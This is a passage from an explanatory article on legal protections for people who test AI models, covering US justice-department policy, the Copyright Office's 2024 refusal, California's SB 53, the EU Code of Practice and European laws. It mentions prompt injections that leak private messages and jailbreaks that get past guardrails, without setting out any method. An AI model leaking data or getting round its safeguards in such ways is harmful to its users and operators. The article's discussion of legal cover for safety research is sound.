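The policy applies to AI models when the flaw is a security flaw. A prompt injection that leaks private messages fits the definition well. Bias, such as a chatbot giving worse career advice to women, fits poorly because it isn't normally a "security flaw or vulnerability". Jailbreaks are in between, because they get past a protective measure but usually produce bad output rather than give access to someone's data.

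HackerOne asked the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop in early 2026 that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". She presented the company's own safe harbor as a way to make progress without further guidance from the department.

The gap probably matters less than it seems. After *Van Buren*, it would be hard to convict subscribers of hacking for what they typed into their own accounts, whether or not they were doing research. More importantly, the policy doesn't stop companies from suing or bind state prosecutors, and the department can change it. In 2021 Missouri's governor called for the prosecution of a journalist who had found teachers' Social Security numbers in the code of a state website. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges, but only after several months.

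### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from the anti-circumvention rule. Security researchers already have one, but to test someone else's computer they need permission from its owner or operator. For a hosted chatbot, the owner or operator is the AI company or its cloud provider.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for a new exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters wanted it to cover other harmful behavior too, and the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee urged the Copyright Office to protect research on AI safety. The Office refused in October 2024, for two main reasons. Much of the research, such as typing prompts to get around guardrails, didn't appear to involve circumvention. And the researchers' difficulty was that companies controlled access to the models and could suspend accounts,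 which an exemption from copyright law wouldn't change.

The petitioners lost, but the decision supports the case for a technical safe harbor because the Office in effect agreed that account suspensions were the larger obstacle. The next round of exemptions is due in October 2027.

### Laws that could protect testers

Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre observed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but had not yet done the same for AI safety research. No federal statute appears to have filled that gap since. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, protects certain employees who report serious dangers. It also gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state, but it doesn't protect outsiders from losing their accounts because of how they found a problem.

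Congress could void terms that forbid good-faith testing, as it voided terms that stop customers from posting bad reviews. A company couldn't withdraw that protection or reserve it for people it favors. But lawmakers would have to define good-faith testing for every AI product. The law would also need to forbid retaliation, because voiding a term wouldn't stop a company from closing a researcher's account for some other stated reason.

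The EU has gone further, though mostly through a voluntary code. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, while Meta refused to sign the code.

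This looks very much like a legal and technical safe harbor. But the evaluators are people the company chooses by its own criteria and gives access to a model so they can help monitor it after release. A student who tests a chatbot without applying probably isn't one of them. It is also unclear whether invited bounty hunters are. If they are, the non-disclosure agreements they sign would be hard to reconcile with the 30-day limit.

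EU law can also override terms that block research. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting its public data. The act covers large online platforms and search engines, and Davidson and colleagues found it unclear whether it also covers language models. Even if it does, the right to collect public data doesn't include a right to jailbreak a model.

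Some European countries protect security researchers directly. Since 2023, Belgium has let people look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent if they do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find. Lawmakers wrote these rules with networks and software in mind, so a tester can't be sure the rules cover a jailbreak, especially of a model that runs on servers abroad.

A company cannot exempt researchers from criminal law by contract. In November 2025, the British government proposed making it legal for approved AI developers and child protection groups to test whether AI models can produce images of child abuse. For material this harmful, advance approval seems better than having a court decide afterward whether the tester meant well.
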